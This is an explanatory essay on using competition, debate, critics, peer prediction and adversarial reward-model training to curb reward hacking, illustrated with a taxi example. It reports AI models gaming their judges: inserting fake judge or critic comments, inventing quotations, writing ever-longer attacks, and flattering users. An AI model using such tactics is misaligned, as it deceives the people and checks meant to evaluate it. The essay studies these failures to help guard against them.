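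Selection can have a similar effect without any written reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents in one condition evolved to use fewer tokens (the pieces of text by which model use is usually priced) and became less accurate. Nobody had told them the payment rule or given them feedback. The researchers note that this looks somewhat like reward hacking, although they had not specified a reward.

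### Why an opponent can help a judge

Competition can help correct a bad objective when opponents expose each other's errors. In debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Each earns reward by winning, so each has a reason to find faults in the other's case.

Suppose a judge assessing a recording of a half-hour taxi ride can examine only 10 of its 1,800 seconds. If the taxi splashes people in a queue during one second, a judge who picks seconds at random has about a 0.6% chance of seeing it. An opponent that has studied the whole recording can name the second, and the judge needs to check only that one. If the opponent invents a splash, the judge looks and sees that the people are dry. Checking an accusation can be much easier than finding the fault, which is why debate might let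 a judge supervise a system more capable than itself.

The opponent only has to find the splash, because the judge supplies the information about what people want. Debate therefore works only if the judge can check that the fault happened and recognises it as a fault.

### Training models to debate

The strongest evidence from training comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned reward according to how many of the judge's eight votes accepted it. In debate, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. If the solver earned $r$, the critic earned $1 - r$.

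Without a critic, the model learned to game the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained such comments. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate with the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping that accuracy as training continues matters more than the extra two points, because a designer without an answer key can't tell when to stop. Some of the delay in gaming the reward may reflect slower learning, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch for solutions.

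A contest between two solutions did not have the same benefit. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the model gamed the judge faster than in the baseline. This setup is more like the contests for customers, where the audience compares two messages but nobody checks either for errors.

Critics can game judges too. When the researchers put no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to gaming the judge unless the designer restricts the players. They describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

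A weaker judge made the problem worse. When the judge had to answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply improved both the verdicts and the solutions, although its replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

### When does a critic help?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which a critic improves a judge's verdicts, without training the debaters or judges. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. They compared the results with those of a judge that heard only from the model that proposed the answer.

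The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. There, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own after the critic had spoken. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the example of the drive, where an accusation is useful only if the judge looks at the recording.

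People seem to benefit from debate as well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific topics before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half started with a mistaken view. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after a conversation with a single model arguing for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19.

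The judges chose between two answers, so 57.6% accuracy is not far above guessing. A reward based on such verdicts would be wrong about two times in five. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

Style can also sway a human judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a technique that exploits first impressions. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed at least one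 AI judge's verdict, so an average trick may have a smaller effect. But training would similarly favour tricks that win.

### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction tries to score answers without a judge who knows the truth, by asking several agents the same question and scoring each answer by its relation to the others. The obvious version, which rewards agents for agreeing, has a serious flaw.

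Suppose a taxi soaks the queue on half of its drives, and two witnesses who report whether it did are rewarded for agreeing. Each witness is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both report honestly, they agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of drives. If both always say "dry", they agree every time and get more reward.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a better version to language models. It scores one participant's answer by how much it helps another model, the expert, predict a second participant's answer. One way to write such a score is

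$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first answer})}{P(\text{second answer})}.$$

A witness who always says "dry" now earns nothing, because the expert learns nothing from that answer. If both witnesses are honest, each averages about 0.32 bits per drive. When the second witness is honest, the first can't do better by distorting what they saw, because distortion can't make their report more informative about the second witness's answer. Honesty can therefore be rewarded even though nobody checks whether the queue got wet.

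The witnesses can still agree on the wrong thing. Suppose it rains on half of the drives, and both witnesses always know when it rained but the expert doesn't. If both say "wet" when it rained and "dry" when it didn't, regardless of what happened to the queue, each answer predicts the other perfectly and they earn a full bit per drive, three times what they would earn by answering honestly. They would earn the same if they both swapped the two words. The score measures what the answers have in common, whether or not that is relevant to the question.

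Copies of one model are especially likely to share such irrelevant signals, including the same mistakes. Including an expert who can see the weather would remove that particular opportunity, but the designer would have to think of doing so. Even honest witnesses would establish only that the people in the queue got wet. The designer would still have to ask people who know whether anyone minded.

### Training the reward model against its exploiters

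A reward model is a network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour. It can serve as the reward when nobody can write one by hand, but a policy that trains on it for long enough tends to find behaviour that the model overrates. A designer could use a second policy to search for such behaviour and then correct the model.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find answers that fool leading reward models, then adds those answers to the models' training data. It reports that the resulting models were harder to game and led to better policies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained on hardened reward models were preferred by an AI judge and drifted less from their starting point. Both results are consistent with less gaming, but a policy could also score well with an AI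 judge by exploiting a weakness that the judge shares with the reward model.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two opponents while keeping the reward model fixed. A hacker searches for answers that the reward model overrates, and an auditor learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one type of task helped suppress exploits in others, which is some evidence that the method works beyond the cases it trained on. But a hacker that had learned to game programming tasks also became more likely to flatter users, though it had not been rewarded for flattery.

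Kenton and colleagues still provide the most direct measurements on held-out tasks. They kept the judge fixed, trained a critic to help it, and had correct answers to measure gaming against. The taxi has no such answers, so somebody has to decide whether a high score means the search has found an exploit or excellent driving. A reward model that learned to lower the score of whatever the policy did would penalise good driving as well. The self-taught judge of Li and colleagues failed in a similar way, and ended up rejecting nearly every answer.

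### Who picks the winner, and for what?

In these experiments, the agents' behavior usually depended more on what won than on what they were told to do. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for objecting and learned to find fault with almost everything. They also told some solvers to give wrong answers, but those solvers learned to answer correctly because correct answers were more likely to win. The writing agents in *Moloch's Bargain* were told to be truthful, but their audience rewarded them for being persuasive.

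Changing what earns reward can make competition less harmful. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates markets in which firms undercut one another until the market collapses, or one seller uses many false identities to flood the market with fraudulent offers. The researchers trained a fairly small model to keep these markets healthy. The model scored higher on their measure of market health than all the leading models they tested, and its presence also helped competitors without this training. The result depends on how they defined a healthy market, and they did not test the model against opponents that keep adapting.

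Suppose that two taxi firms start with equal shares of a city's rides, and that only one slows down for puddles to avoid soaking pedestrians. Neither firm changes how it drives. Passengers prefer the faster firm, so its rides grow by 2% a month relative to the other's. After five years it has about 77% of the rides, since $1.02^{60} \approx 3.3$. Suppose instead that the city council also cuts the faster firm's permitted rides by 5% a month for as long as it keeps soaking people. The ratio of its rides to the other firm's then shrinks by about 3% a month, and after five years it has about 13% of the rides.

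The council can do this only if it hears about the splashes. Once it penalises splashes, the careful firm has a reason to film its rival at bus stops. The footage helps as long as the council can tell real splashes from staged ones.
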